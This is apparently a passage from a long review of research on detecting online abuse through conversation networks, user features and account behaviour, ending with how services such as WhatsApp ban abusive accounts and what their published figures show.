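One reason to wait for later messages before classifying a message is that an abuser cannot control how other people react. If five friends join in after an insult, the network changes however the insult was spelled. But by then the victim has read the insult. Papegnies, Labatut and colleagues present the first version of the method in *Graph-based Features for Automatic Online Abuse Detection* (2017), and concede that it cannot stop the fifth message in a torrent of insults. That version used about 100 messages before and 100 after the message being classified. The best setting in 2019 needs 675 later messages, which could take a long time to arrive in a quiet chat room.

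The 2019 paper measured what a service would lose by not waiting:

| Messages used | F1, all measures | F1, selected measures |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the target only | 79.03 (153 measures) | 79.02 (8 measures) |
| From the target onwards only | 78.28 (153) | 76.01 (11) |
| Both sides, in one network | 82.17 (153) | 82.65 (6) |
| All three networks | 83.89 (459) | 82.65 (10) |

Acting on a message at once, without waiting for replies, lowers performance by just under five points. The messages before the target were slightly more useful than those after it, which surprised the researchers because they had built the method around reactions. When they used only a short stretch of conversation, the earlier messages were much more useful. A service may therefore gain very little by waiting for a handful of replies.

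When Papegnies and colleagues read a sample of the logs, they found that the author of a reported message had usually been in the conversation for a while, and that the reported message was not their first suspicious one. The messages before the reported one therefore often contain abuse and other people's reactions to it, so we can't conclude that the detector predicts abuse before it starts. A detector that flags the reported message as soon as it appears may still act after the victim has been abused, though it could spare them further abuse.

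### Adding the words

The same team then combined the network with the text in *Abusive Language Detection in Online Conversations by Combining Content- and Graph-based Features* (Cécillon, Labatut and colleagues, 2019). They used the 655 abusive SpaceOrigin messages and an equal number of ordinary ones. In the earlier paper, balancing the two groups this way had by itself raised the network detector's F1 from 83.89 to 88.87.

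| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (29 features) | 78.59 | 83.61 | 81.02 |
| Network (459 measures) | 90.21 | 87.63 | 88.90 |
| One classifier given all 488 numbers | 91.25 | 89.45 | 90.34 |
| Third classifier given only the two detectors' scores | 94.10 | 92.43 | 93.26 |

The text and network detectors made partly different mistakes, so combining them helped. Giving the combined detector only their two scores worked better than giving it all 488 features, perhaps because 1,310 messages are too few to learn from so many.

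Even the best combination was not accurate enough to monitor the whole chat. Its precision and recall on the balanced data imply that it wrongly flagged 5.8% of ordinary messages, and only about one message in 5,200 in SpaceOrigin's database was confirmed abuse. At those error rates, running it on all four million messages would catch about 720 of the 779 confirmed abusive messages and flag some 233,000 others. Some of the others would be abuse that nobody had reported, but moderators would still face hundreds of false alarms for each confirmed case. The 2017 paper had recommended using the network method to alert moderators rather than to punish users automatically, but these figures suggest moderators would get too many alerts to handle. Ranking complaints, as in the Okey study, seems more realistic, but none of these experiments tested that, because they compared upheld reports with random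 messages instead of with rejected reports.

*Conversation-Based Multimodal Abuse Detection Through Text and Graph Embeddings* (Cécillon, Labatut and Dufour, 2025) replaced the old text features with CamemBERT, a French language model, and returned to the unbalanced data. It reports macro F1 instead of the F1 for abusive messages alone, so its scores are not comparable with the 83.89 from 2019. The old text features scored 75.21, CamemBERT 81.02 and the network measures 83.40, so better text analysis closed most of the gap. Combining CamemBERT with the network measures raised the score to 87.06, so the network measures still helped. However, CamemBERT saw only the message itself, and a current language model that could read the whole conversation might benefit less from the network measures.

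The two kinds of detector disagreed on some messages, and these show what each can miss. When a player told someone, in French, to get the hell out of "my chat", the text detector caught it, but the network detector missed it because nobody reacted and the discussion carried on. This is a problem for any method that relies on reactions, because people are often advised to ignore bullies. Only the network detector caught "shoutout to Yuuki!", which looks friendly but which its author had posted over and over. It also caught a disdainful message with no rude words, sent as two players were starting to quarrel.

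To describe the networks with less computation, the team replaced the hand-picked measures with learned embeddings in *Graph embeddings for Abusive Language Detection* (Cécillon, Labatut and colleagues, 2021). The networks in that study had 46 people and 500 links on average. In the 2025 comparison, the best embedding scored 80.61 and took seven minutes to process the dataset, compared with nearly four hours for the full set of measures. That embedding relies on a program that reads messages and marks each link as friendly or hostile, so it fails the rewording test. But GraphWave, an embedding that doesn't use those marks, scored 80.34, so reading the messages added almost nothing.

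### Wikipedia, school chats and Reddit

Nearly all the good results come from one game, and the method has done worse elsewhere. In *WAC*, Cécillon, Labatut and colleagues (2020) tested the combined text-and-network detector on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. They matched human labels for abuse to about 193,000 comments and reconstructed the conversations around them. For personal attacks, the detector's macro F1 was 75.5, compared with 86.0 for Perspective, Google's text classifier. The results for aggression and toxicity were similar.

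The researchers blame their simple text features and the shape of the conversations. A Wikipedia conversation has 13 messages on average and splits into branches of about four, so a method designed for hundreds of messages in a single stream has little to measure. They also note that Wikipedia's editors delete abusive comments quickly, often before many people respond. This is good for the victims but removes the evidence the detector relies on. A detector that waits for reactions may therefore be least useful on services with fast moderators.

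In *Addressing Antisocial Behavior in Multi-Party Dialogs Through Multimodal Representation Learning*, Bakarou, El Messoussi and Ollagnier (2025) tested similar networks on 36 group chats in which French pupils acted out cyberbullying. The best F1 for detecting abusive messages from the network alone was 0.566, while a coin toss would score about 0.5. Text alone reached 0.697, and the two together reached 0.718. The network did slightly better than text at sorting participants into bullies, victims and their supporters, with 0.296 against 0.283, but both scores are poor. Its links were also marked as friendly or hostile based on human readers' labels, so even this small advantage did not come from behaviour alone.

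These chats were short, averaging 87 messages, and acted, so they may not resemble real bullying. But the low scores probably have a deeper cause. Every conversation in the set was hostile, and the detector had to pick out the abusive messages within it, whereas the ordinary messages in the SpaceOrigin studies came mostly from unrelated conversations. Two neighbouring messages have almost the same surroundings, so measures of the whole conversation can hardly distinguish an insult from the victim's reply to it. The author's position might help, but a victim who answers back can be just as central as the bully. The method may be better at finding hostile conversations than at identifying the message or person responsible.

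Bakarou and colleagues say that network detectors flag too much, but in their error analysis, two of the three text models did too. The network detectors wrongly flagged between 40% and 50% of the harmless messages, and those two text models wrongly flagged 47% or more.

On Reddit, each comment is attached to the one it answers, so researchers don't have to guess who is replying to whom. In *Graphically Speaking*, Nouri, Cointet and Clavel (2025) built networks from Reddit conversations in which each point is a comment instead of a person. They kept roughly what a user would see before replying: the original post, its five top-rated replies, the best answer to each of those, and the chain of comments leading to the target. Annotators labelled one comment, "No u", as abusive because it belongs to a chain of replies that began with a homophobic insult. For about a third of the abusive comments,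 annotators recorded needing the context to decide.

The detector passes information along the reply links, much as GraphSAGE does between accounts. Its best F1, 0.76, came from three rounds of passing, which typically brought in only five comments. It did better than models given the target comment alone or with its context as one continuous text. It also doesn't have to wait for anyone to react. However, the information it passes is a language model's summary of each comment's words, so disguised spelling could still mislead it.

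## What surveys of the research found

Most of the results so far come from studies in which one team tested one detector on one service. Literature surveys collect such results, but many of the gains they report come from a single set of tweets, in which three people wrote most of the hateful ones. The surveys are therefore limited evidence on whether information about users improves detection in general.

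### Eight kinds of feature

In their 2017 survey of hate speech detection, Schmidt and Wiegand sort the features researchers had tried into eight kinds. Six start from the words of a message: counts of words and characters, groups of similar words, sentiment, lists of slurs, grammar, and background knowledge such as the stereotype that girls use lipstick. The seventh covers images, video and sound. The eighth is meta-information, which describes a message or its author.

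Schmidt and Wiegand say that background information about a user "may be very predictive", because somebody who has written hate speech before may do it again. They list other common kinds of meta-information, such as the number of posts a user has written, the number of replies to a post and the user's location, but report that most had not proved effective. Chaudhry and Lease (2020), in *You Are What You Tweet*, quote the remark about repeat offenders to support a detector that uses people's past tweets, but leave out the disappointing results for other meta-information.

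Even the evidence about repeat offenders was limited in 2017. One of the survey's main examples is a 2012 study by Xiang and colleagues, who divided Twitter users into good and bad by how many offensive terms they used. They trained their detector on all the bad users' tweets as examples of hate speech. This method assumes that users with a bad record keep writing hate speech, and the record itself is based on the wording of their tweets.

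Two studies of Instagram also contradict each other. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2015) found that posts with more comments were more likely to involve hate speech, while Zhong and colleagues (2016) found the opposite. Zhong's team suspected that their meta-information was of little use because they studied celebrities, whose accounts may behave quite differently from other people's.

Klubička and Fernández (2018), in *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*, counted replies between users in one Twitter dataset. Only 0.4% of the hateful tweets had received such a reply, compared with 7.2% of the others. Cheng and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in comment sections. The Twitter count excludes replies from anyone outside the dataset, and because very few people wrote the hateful tweets, it may mostly reflect how others treated those people.

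Schmidt and Wiegand conclude that meta-information may help, depending on its exact type and the source of the data. That conclusion still seems right.

### Gains over text alone

Most of the comparisons that later surveys cite use the dataset from *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016), which contains more than 16,000 tweets labelled as racist, sexist or neither. Waseem and Hovy tested whether facts about a tweet's author improved a text classifier that used character n-grams, which are short runs of letters. Only gender improved it, and they had to guess gender from names and profiles, which worked for about half of the users.

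Other researchers added more information to their own text classifiers. Unsvåg and Gambäck (2018), in *The Effects of User Features on Twitter Hate Speech Detection*, tried follower counts and activity. Qian, ElSherief and colleagues (2018) used a neural network to summarise each author's recent tweets, along with similar tweets by other people. Mishra, Del Tredici and colleagues (2018) built a graph of who followed whom and computed node embeddings with node2vec, which learns from random walks much as DeepWalk does. The 2021 review by Mishra and colleagues brings these results together (F1 is out of 100):

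| Added to the text | Researchers | F1, text alone | F1 with the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Waseem and Hovy | 73.89 | 73.93 |
| Gender, follower counts, activity and profile settings | Unsvåg and Gambäck | 83 | 86 |
| Recent tweets by the author, similar tweets by others | Qian and colleagues | 70.3 | 77.4 |
| Follower graph (racist tweets) | Mishra, Del Tredici and colleagues | 72.28 | 75.09 |
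| Follower graph (sexist tweets) | Mishra, Del Tredici and colleagues | 72.09 | 82.75 |

In 2019, the researchers who built the follower graph added tweets to it, linking each one to its author. F1 rose to 79.49 for racist tweets and 84.44 for sexist ones, mainly because the detector raised fewer false alarms. According to the review, the earlier version had made some faulty generalisations about connected users because it relied on links alone.

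All these detectors still use the text of the tweet they classify, so the table can show what user information adds to text but not how well it would work in place of text. Das and colleagues' test of links alone, described earlier, is better evidence on that question.

Some of the additions are not behavioural either. Qian and colleagues' user histories and the tweets in the 2019 graph are text, and gender is a personal attribute. The clearest behavioural addition is the 2018 follower graph, which improved F1 by 2.8 points for racism and 10.7 for sexism.

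The review concludes that information about users improves detection more when it covers more of their surroundings, with gender adding hardly anything and social graphs adding a lot. (Its three authors also worked on both of the follower-graph detectors.) This ranking is plausible but rough. Scores for text alone range from 70 to 83 on versions of the same dataset, because the teams used different text classifiers, combined the labels differently and did not all calculate F1 in the same way.

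Two results in the review come from other data. Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2017) used Gazzetta, a Greek news portal, to test the detector mentioned earlier that sorts users by their share of abusive comments. Users with more than ten comments, at least two-thirds of them abusive, went into the worst group. Adding information about users raised AUC from 0.792 to 0.807. Del Tredici and colleagues (2019) added a graph of retweets to a text classifier on a different Twitter dataset, which raised its F1 score by five points.

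### No typical hateful account

The three-point gain that the review credits to Unsvåg and Gambäck looks less solid in their own paper. They first compared users who had written at least one hateful tweet with all other users, using the Waseem and Hovy tweets, a Portuguese dataset and a small German one. They found no correlation between hateful text and the characteristics of the users who wrote it.

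Numbers of followers, accounts followed, posts and likes overlapped heavily between hateful users and other users. Profile settings differed a little, but not consistently across languages. In the English data, 60% of hateful users had customised their profile, compared with 72% of the others. In the Portuguese and German data, hateful users were slightly more likely to have customised theirs.

This seems to conflict with Ribeiro and colleagues, who found that hateful users had newer and busier accounts. But their annotators judged whole profiles, whereas Unsvåg and Gambäck classified anyone with a single hateful tweet as a hateful user. The ordinary users were also a poor comparison group, at least in English. Waseem and Hovy had collected the English tweets mainly by searching for terms connected with abuse, and a user with no hateful tweets in the dataset may have written some elsewhere.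 Unsvåg and Gambäck also didn't examine account age or the time between posts, which were the two most informative features in Chatzakou and colleagues' study of bullies.

They then added the same characteristics to a text classifier:

| Added to the text | F1, English | F1, Portuguese | F1, German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Gender | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Followers and accounts followed | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
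| Posts and likes | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Profile settings and public lists | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| All of these | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.65 |

The three-point gain appears only in English and only with all ten features, four of which are profile features that the review doesn't mention. The same combination produced no gain in Portuguese or German.

These averages also obscure how well the classifiers detected hateful tweets, because ordinary tweets outnumber them. With text alone, the German classifier found one of the 33 hateful tweets in its test set (3%) and still scored 0.65. In Portuguese, adding follower counts raised the average, but the number of hateful tweets caught fell from 60 to 56, according to the paper's counts of correct decisions.

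In English, the average understates the improvement in detecting hateful tweets. With all the features, the classifier caught 1,048 of 1,444 hateful tweets, or 73%. The paper gives two conflicting figures for text alone, 43% and 58%, but the gain is large even against the higher one. On the paper's figures, F1 for hateful tweets rose from 0.68 to about 0.76.

Surprisingly, characteristics that barely distinguish hateful users from others help a great deal in finding hateful tweets. This is probably because the comparison of users counts each person once, while the comparison of tweets counts every tweet. A feature that identifies three people makes almost no difference among 2,108 users, but it makes a large one if those three wrote most of the hateful tweets.

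### Three prolific users

Klubička and Fernández downloaded the Waseem and Hovy dataset in May 2017, when 16,172 of its tweets were still available, and counted who had written the hateful ones:

| Label | Tweets | Authors | Most prolific authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist | 1,942 | 5 | One wrote 1,927 |
| Sexist | 3,126 | 523 | Two wrote 1,320 and 964 |

Three people wrote 4,211 of the 5,068 hateful tweets, or 83%. Other researchers give slightly different counts, partly because tweets kept disappearing. By 2020, Chaudhry and Lease could find only six of the racist tweets, so nobody can repeat the experiments on racism by downloading the data again.

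The skew came partly from how Waseem and Hovy collected the tweets. Because hate speech is rare, they searched for 17 terms and also identified a few prolific users from the results. This produced plenty of examples, but not from many different people.

Suppose a program flags every tweet by those three users and nothing else. If the dataset contains none of their ordinary tweets, the program's precision is 1 and its recall is 0.83, which gives an F1 of 0.91. That is higher than any score in the review's table, but the program would not detect abuse by anyone else.

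The detectors in the table did not receive users' names, but other information can identify a person just as well, and may have done so for Founta and colleagues' network. Klubička and Fernández ranked features by how much they revealed about which tweets would get likes. Account age was exactly as informative as the user's ID number, both among hateful tweets and among the others. Few people join at the same moment, so an account's exact age identifies its user almost as well as a name. An account's position in a follower graph can also identify its user.

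The labelling rules made the author matter even more. Under one rule, annotators were to label an ambiguous tweet hateful if it was on a relevant topic and its author had an offensive screen name. The main author of the racist tweets had an anti-Islam screen name. A detector that recognised the author could therefore reproduce the labels of some tweets without learning anything about hate speech.

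Recognising individual users probably doesn't explain all the gains. One person wrote 99% of the racist tweets, so a detector that had learned to recognise that account should have done far better than the follower graph's score of 75 on racism. Perhaps the account had few links to others in the dataset, so the graph contained little information about it. Recognition more easily explains the larger gain on sexism, where two people wrote 73% of the tweets.

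The 2021 review warns about datasets in which a few users write most of the comments, or which include only a user's abusive comments. It adds that the second problem can make homophily look more useful than it is. But the review doesn't apply this warning to the gains it reports from the Waseem and Hovy tweets.

### Testing detectors on new people

*Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) re-examined detectors with very high published scores. One had a published F1 of 93 on the Waseem and Hovy data, but its developers had let it learn word meanings from the test tweets as well as the training tweets. Arango and colleagues corrected that, then dealt with the prolific users.

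Arango and colleagues allowed at most 250 tweets per user for each label and added hateful tweets from a dataset by Davidson and colleagues (2017) to include more users. They also put all of a person's tweets in either the training data or the test data, so that the detector was tested only on people whose tweets it had not been trained on. Scores were much lower than when one person's tweets could appear in both. In a 2021 version of the paper, they say the field's almost perfect results hold only within specific datasets.

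The cap reduces the skew but does not remove it. Three users with 250 tweets each could still account for about a quarter of the 2,920 hateful tweets in the new dataset.

Chaudhry and Lease agree that datasets need more authors, but they object to treating the use of a user's history as cheating. Social media companies have that history, and people who write hate speech often do it repeatedly. In the older experiments, a detector learned about a user's past only if some of that person's tweets happened to be in the training data. Chaudhry and Lease argue that researchers should supply the history deliberately and measure what it adds.

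They did this by downloading up to 20 recent tweets by each author. Their detector turned the tweet it was judging into a list of numbers, did the same for the author's recent tweets, and used both lists. They tested it once with tweets divided at random and once with users kept apart:

| Hateful label | F1, random split, text alone | With history | F1, users kept apart, text alone | With history |
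|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist (Waseem and Hovy) | 70.7 | 81.9 | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| Hateful (Davidson and colleagues) | 33.6 | 34.1 | 31.0 | 30.3 |
| Hateful (combined data with the 250-tweet cap) | 76.4 | 79.8 | 68.5 | 69.8 |

The text classifier's score on sexism fell by nearly half when it was tested on users who were not in its training data. Text classifiers can also recognise individuals, by their favourite words and subjects, so the skewed data had inflated the scores on both sides of the earlier comparisons. Some of the drop may have occurred because the classifier had far fewer sexist tweets to learn from whenever the most prolific sexist user was in the test data. Separating training users from test users made little difference in the data from Davidson and colleagues, where 566 people wrote the 1,118 hateful tweets.

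The benefit of history shrank as well, from 11.2 points to 3.0 on sexism and from 3.4 to 1.3 on the combined data. Every tweet by one person comes with the same summary of their recent tweets, so with a random split the summary identifies the author. Chaudhry and Lease suggest that history failed to help on the Davidson data because many of those users had few tweets left to download. That can't be the main reason, since F1 averaged over the labels rose only from 70.1 to 70.3 even for users with at least 16 tweets.

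Their argument for using history is sound, but their experiment doesn't quite test it. The 20 tweets were the latest ones at the time of the download, so some may have been written after the tweet being judged, and a real service wouldn't have those yet. Keeping users apart also means the experiment tests only whether people with similar histories behave alike. To find out whether a person's own record predicts what they do next, researchers would need a few messages from each of many users, and would have to predict the later messages using only the earlier ones. Cheng and colleagues came closer when they predicted bans from users' first five to ten posts.

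Disguised spellings would affect a record of moderators' past decisions less than they affect past tweets, which are also text. The review's closest evidence of what such a record adds is the result from Gazzetta, a small gain of 0.015 in AUC.

Mishra and colleagues concluded in their 2019 survey that profiling users significantly improves on the best text-based detectors. Later tests support a more modest claim, that information about users often adds a few points when the detector has not seen those users before, and sometimes adds nothing.

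### Surveys since 2023

Text still dominated the field in 2023. Mane, Kundu and Sharma (2023), in *A Survey on Online User Aggression*, reviewed work published since 2018 and counted the features that detectors of aggressive posts used. Numerical representations of words made up about 37% of the choices, emotional features 20% and grammatical features 19%. The survey mentions account and network features only briefly, in a passage that also covers images. The examples it gives are account age, numbers of posts and lists, and links to other users.

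The shortage of suitable data may be one reason. Of the 14 datasets in their main table, only the one by Chatzakou and colleagues labels users instead of posts. Mane and colleagues say that research on detecting aggressive content remains largely separate from research on how aggressive people behave, and they call for more work that combines the two.

The 2026 survey by Kath and colleagues describes systems that do combine the two, mostly to find fake or coordinated accounts. As in Qiao and colleagues' experiment, a language model summarises each account as numbers for a graph neural network. One such system, FraudSquad, looks for fake product reviews written by language models. It can connect accounts that post at the same time and write in similar ways. Kath and colleagues report that it had 44% better precision than the best earlier methods. Another system, Social-LLM, trains on small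 samples of a network's links to handle very large networks.

These results are newer than the gains in the 2021 review, but they still don't show how well behaviour alone identifies abusive users. FraudSquad's 44% comes from comparing whole systems, so both its language model and its graph may have contributed.

The survey also reports that GPT-4, now an old model, reached F1 scores above 0.75 on standard tests when given only a definition of the abuse and no labelled examples. The gains in the 2021 review were over much weaker text classifiers, which made more mistakes that information about users could correct. Better classifiers don't necessarily make that information redundant, though, since conversation networks still improved on a language model in Cécillon and colleagues' 2025 study.

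## What online services say they use

Researchers usually work with the data a service lets outsiders see. The service also holds internet addresses, login times, blocks and reports, but companies rarely explain how they use these records. Between April and June 2021, Pfefferkorn, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, sent a questionnaire about this to 58 people connected with more than 50 companies and organisations. In 2022 she published an analysis of 13 answers from 11 of these organisations. Six answers came from people who agreed to name their services: WhatsApp, the messaging services of Facebook and Instagram (one answer for both), Wikidata, Yahoo Groups, and two small discussion sites, MetaFilter and Lobsters. The other seven answers were anonymous and included ones from a major social media platform, an email service and a provider of encrypted messaging.

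### Content-oblivious techniques

Pfefferkorn calls a technique content-oblivious if it works even when the service cannot read users' messages at will. Metadata analysis and limits on forwarding and group size are content-oblivious. User reports often show moderators the offending message, but they are still content-oblivious because a user chose to share it. Automatically scanning all messages is content-dependent.

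"Content-oblivious" is therefore a broader term than "behavioural", because it also covers the text attached to a report. That text may well determine the outcome of a case, but it isn't a behavioural signal, unlike the number of reports against an account.

All 13 providers accepted reports of abuse, and 12 accepted them inside the app. Pfefferkorn counts each answer as one provider. Ten had people review messages. Nine used metadata, nine scanned content automatically, and eight did both. Seven limited the size of groups, and seven limited sharing or forwarding.

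All nine services that used metadata looked at internet addresses, account names and the frequency of actions, such as messages sent per minute. Eight used the account's age and earlier reports against it, and seven used the profile picture and the email address. Only five used the social graph, despite the attention it gets from researchers. Pfefferkorn did not ask why, but an email service or a chat app may have less information about its users' friendships than Facebook does.

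A few respondents described their methods. Lobsters prevents accounts from inviting new members or linking to websites that nobody has posted there before, for up to 70 days after they join. It also stops accounts from posting once other users have flagged them heavily. Yahoo Groups staff started from groups they had confirmed were sharing child abuse images, looked up which other groups the members belonged to, and recommended those groups for moderators to check. This is much like Ribeiro and colleagues' method of spreading suspicion along reposts, except that it uses shared membership instead of reposts and a person makes the final decision.

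### Which method providers prefer for each type of abuse

Pfefferkorn asked the metadata users which types of abuse they used it to detect. She also asked all 13 providers to choose the most useful method for each type from three options:

| Type of abuse | Use metadata to detect it (of 9) | Scanning most useful (of 13) | Metadata most useful (of 13) | User reports most useful (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
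| Spam | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bots and inauthentic behaviour | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Phishing and malware | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Child sexual abuse images | 8 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Grooming and other child exploitation | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Harassment, threats and extortion | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Terrorism | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Adult pornography | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Hate speech | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
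| Copyright and similar infringement | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Self-harm | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

(The missing answers are mostly "don't know" or "not applicable".)

User reports got the most votes for nine of the twelve types of abuse. Metadata led for none, though it tied with the other two methods for spam. Among the nine providers that also scan content, metadata led for bots, with three votes to two each for scanning and user reports. User reports still led in that group for harassment and hate speech, with five votes each.

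The size of a service seems to affect which method it prefers. Lobsters, MetaFilter and Wikidata, with between 2,000 and 24,000 active users each, all chose reports as the best way to find bots. Among the ten large providers, metadata came first for bots, spam and misinformation, but never by more than one vote, which is weak evidence. The difference makes sense, though, because on a site with 2,000 regulars somebody will probably notice a bot and tell the owner, while a service with a billion users needs a program that detects accounts sending far too many messages.

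The answers offer some support for using behaviour instead of text to detect abuse that consists of doing something too often or with too many accounts. They offer little support for doing so with harassment and hate speech. Five of the nine providers that used metadata applied it to harassment, but only one of all thirteen providers considered it the most useful method. For hate speech, two of the nine used it, five did not, and two gave no clear answer. Most providers relied on recipients, who read the messages, to find these kinds of abuse.

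A provider that says it uses metadata against a type of abuse may also use it only in a limited way. One provider runs models on metadata to select content for human review, so a person reads the message before deciding anything. The figure of eight for child sexual abuse images may be too high, because two respondents answered the question about metadata by describing hash matching. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images, so it depends on the file's content, not on anyone's conduct.

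### How far to trust thirteen answers

Pfefferkorn recruited many of the respondents through her own and her supervisor's contacts, and most of the organisations were large and American. Nobody checked the answers. The respondents may have given their own opinions instead of their employers', and the one from Yahoo had left the company more than 14 years earlier.

In her questionnaire, Pfefferkorn asked which method was "most useful" without explaining that she meant both how much abuse a method finds and how rarely it raises false alarms. Respondents had to pick one method even if a combination gave them the best results, and they could not pick review by moderators. There were so few respondents that one changed vote would have tied metadata with user reports for bots.

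Other companies' public statements also fit poorly with the results. Pfefferkorn notes that YouTube said automated systems flagged the vast majority of spam comments in the second half of 2020, and that Pinterest said such systems found about two-thirds of the posts it removed for hate speech in the last quarter of that year. Neither company made clear how much these systems relied on content and how much on metadata.

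So the survey is decent evidence that large services routinely use behavioural signals, and use them more against spam and bots than against hate speech, but it is weak evidence about which method works best.

### User reports as a signal

A person who receives an abusive message usually has context that software on the server lacks, such as who the sender is and what happened between them last week. User reports also work on encrypted services, because the victim can read the message and choose to show it to the company.

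User reports come after the victim has seen the message, and many victims never report at all. Pfefferkorn cites a 2021 survey of minors by Thorn, a child-safety organisation. Most were confident they knew how to use reporting tools, but fewer than half had used one to report a potentially harmful encounter. Many felt that the usual reporting menus had no option that described some kinds of sexual approach. Pfefferkorn's own survey of providers also found gaps in reporting menus. Of the 12 providers with in-app reporting, 11 let users report spam, but only eight let them report child sexual abuse images or grooming.

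Many reports are also wrong. When Twitter tried letting users report misinformation, only about 10% of the reports justified any action, compared with 20% to 30% in other policy areas. Moderators of the Okey game upheld 44% of the abuse complaints in Balcı and Salah's study.

Counting reports works better against people who bother many strangers than against people who torment one person. The invented account kestrel_40718 messaged so many people that six of them reported it. If someone sends 200 threatening messages to a former partner, the former partner may be the only person who can report them. To catch that sender, a service has to take a single report seriously, which lets a single false report do more damage. Asking for the messages along with the report helps, but the service then has to judge what they say.

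### When the service cannot read messages

End-to-end encryption limits a service's choice between analysing text and analysing behaviour, because the sender's device scrambles each message so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. WhatsApp has encrypted messages this way by default since 2016, so its servers cannot run a text classifier on them.

In principle, a program on the user's phone could examine messages or photographs before the phone encrypts them, but this idea has met strong resistance. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photographs for known child abuse images as users uploaded them to its iCloud storage. It put the plan on hold within weeks, after privacy and human rights advocates objected. Two researchers who had designed a similar system for encrypted services concluded that their design was dangerous.

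Pfefferkorn argues that encryption would harm the detection of child sexual abuse images much more than the detection of most other abuse, because for most other types, providers already find other methods more useful than scanning. She notes that this assumes providers' opinions reflect how well the methods actually work. Even if they do, scanning could be a provider's second-best method for finding hate speech and still catch posts that nobody reports, which the provider would miss under encryption. Pfefferkorn suggests asking services that have switched to encryption how well content-oblivious methods made up for the loss. That would be a much better test, though she doubts that many companies would answer.

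### WhatsApp's three stages

WhatsApp says in *Stopping Abuse* (2019), its white paper on bulk and automated messaging, that it checks accounts when they register, while they send messages, and when other users complain about them. News reports on WhatsApp's figures for June 2025 and October 2026 list the same three stages.

To register a WhatsApp account, a user must enter a code that WhatsApp sends to their phone number. Thousands of SIM cards are harder to buy than one, especially in countries where buyers must show identification. WhatsApp uses basic account information, the internet address and the phone carrier to distinguish ordinary registrations from bulk ones. It treats an account as more suspicious if someone recently used a similar phone number for abuse or if the computer network has a history of abuse. WhatsApp can refuse such accounts before they send any messages.

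**Messaging.** WhatsApp cannot see the content of messages, but it can see how fast an account sends them. The company says an account is almost certainly abusive if it registers and five minutes later tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds, or if it quickly creates dozens of groups or adds thousands of people to existing groups. WhatsApp bans these accounts automatically.

It also looks for signals that bulk-messaging software may not produce, such as the indicator that shows a recipient when someone is typing. An account that keeps sending messages without ever triggering this indicator looks automated.

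Other cases are less obvious. Suppose a new account messages dozens of people who do not have its number in their contacts. The sender may be starting a spam campaign, or may have changed numbers and be telling friends. WhatsApp then goes back to how suspicious the registration was. It doesn't publish a formula, but a simple way to combine the two pieces of evidence, if they are independent, is:

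odds of spam afterwards = odds of spam at registration × how many times more common the pattern is among spammers

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that the pattern is 20 times more common among spammers. If an account has a 1% chance of being spam at registration, its odds are 1 to 99. Showing the pattern raises them to 20 to 99, a probability of 17%. An account from a network that spammers have recently used might start at 30%, and the same pattern would raise it to 90%. WhatsApp could reasonably ban the second account and leave the first alone, although both behaved the same way after registering.

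Political campaign operators may use bought lists of phone numbers and send messages slowly, so sending speed is a poor way to detect them. WhatsApp therefore limits how many groups an account can create in a given period, and may ban accounts for suspicious group behaviour even if they are not very active.

**Complaints.** WhatsApp offers to block or report the sender whenever someone gets a first message from an unknown number. Blocks and reports both lead its systems to evaluate the account. Because a group could silence someone by agreeing to report them, WhatsApp considers how the two people are connected instead of banning everyone who passes a fixed number of reports. It trusts a report more when it concerns a stranger's first message. If the reported person didn't start the conversation, WhatsApp checks whether the people reporting them have coordinated.

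Detection at one stage can also improve detection at another, because WhatsApp uses banned accounts as training examples. If it once caught a type of spammer after 50 messages, it can catch similar accounts sooner, perhaps at registration. The models may also learn the mistakes in earlier bans, as with Cheng and colleagues' data on moderators. WhatsApp staff review difficult cases and appeals, and in 2019 the company said it wanted to get corrections to its models faster.

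WhatsApp's system has no check for someone who uses one ordinary account to threaten one other person. That sender types by hand, sends messages at a normal speed and may already be in the victim's contacts, so WhatsApp might never notice unless the victim blocks or reports them. The white paper is good evidence that a service can detect mass messaging without reading the messages, but it is barely relevant to private harassment.

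### Accounts removed in 2025 and 2026

In early 2019, WhatsApp was banning more than 2 million accounts a month for bulk or automated behaviour. It made about 20% of these bans at registration, before the accounts had sent any messages that someone could report. Over 75% of all the banned accounts had no recent user report. Subtracting the registration bans leaves more than 55% of the total, or over 1.1 million accounts a month, that WhatsApp banned after registration without a recent report. Those bans were based on what the accounts did after registering, or perhaps on blocks by other users.

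WhatsApp now bans far more accounts each month: tens of millions, according to Meta's *Our Policies Against Scams and Fraud*, an undated page that includes figures for the end of 2025. Many of these accounts had not been reported recently, but the page doesn't give a percentage. Some belong to organised criminals. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that WhatsApp removed 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025.

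More precise numbers exist for India, where WhatsApp has to publish monthly reports under the Information Technology Rules of 2021. The figures below come from news coverage of those reports by NDTV, by Republic World's *WhatsApp’s Crackdown Intensifies* and by Sakshi Post's *WhatsApp's Big Crackdown! Over 44 Lakh Indian Accounts Banned* (2026):

| Month | Accounts banned | Banned before any user report | Share |
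|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | over 9.8 million | about 1.98 million | 20% |
| April 2026 | 5,470,958 | about 1.35 million | 25% |
| October 2026 | 4,429,500 | 1,052,700 | 24% |

The table implies that user reports came before roughly three-quarters of the bans, which is evidence against Republic World's conclusion that proactive enforcement now plays a central role. Behavioural signals may still have helped WhatsApp decide those cases, because its systems evaluate the whole account after a report.

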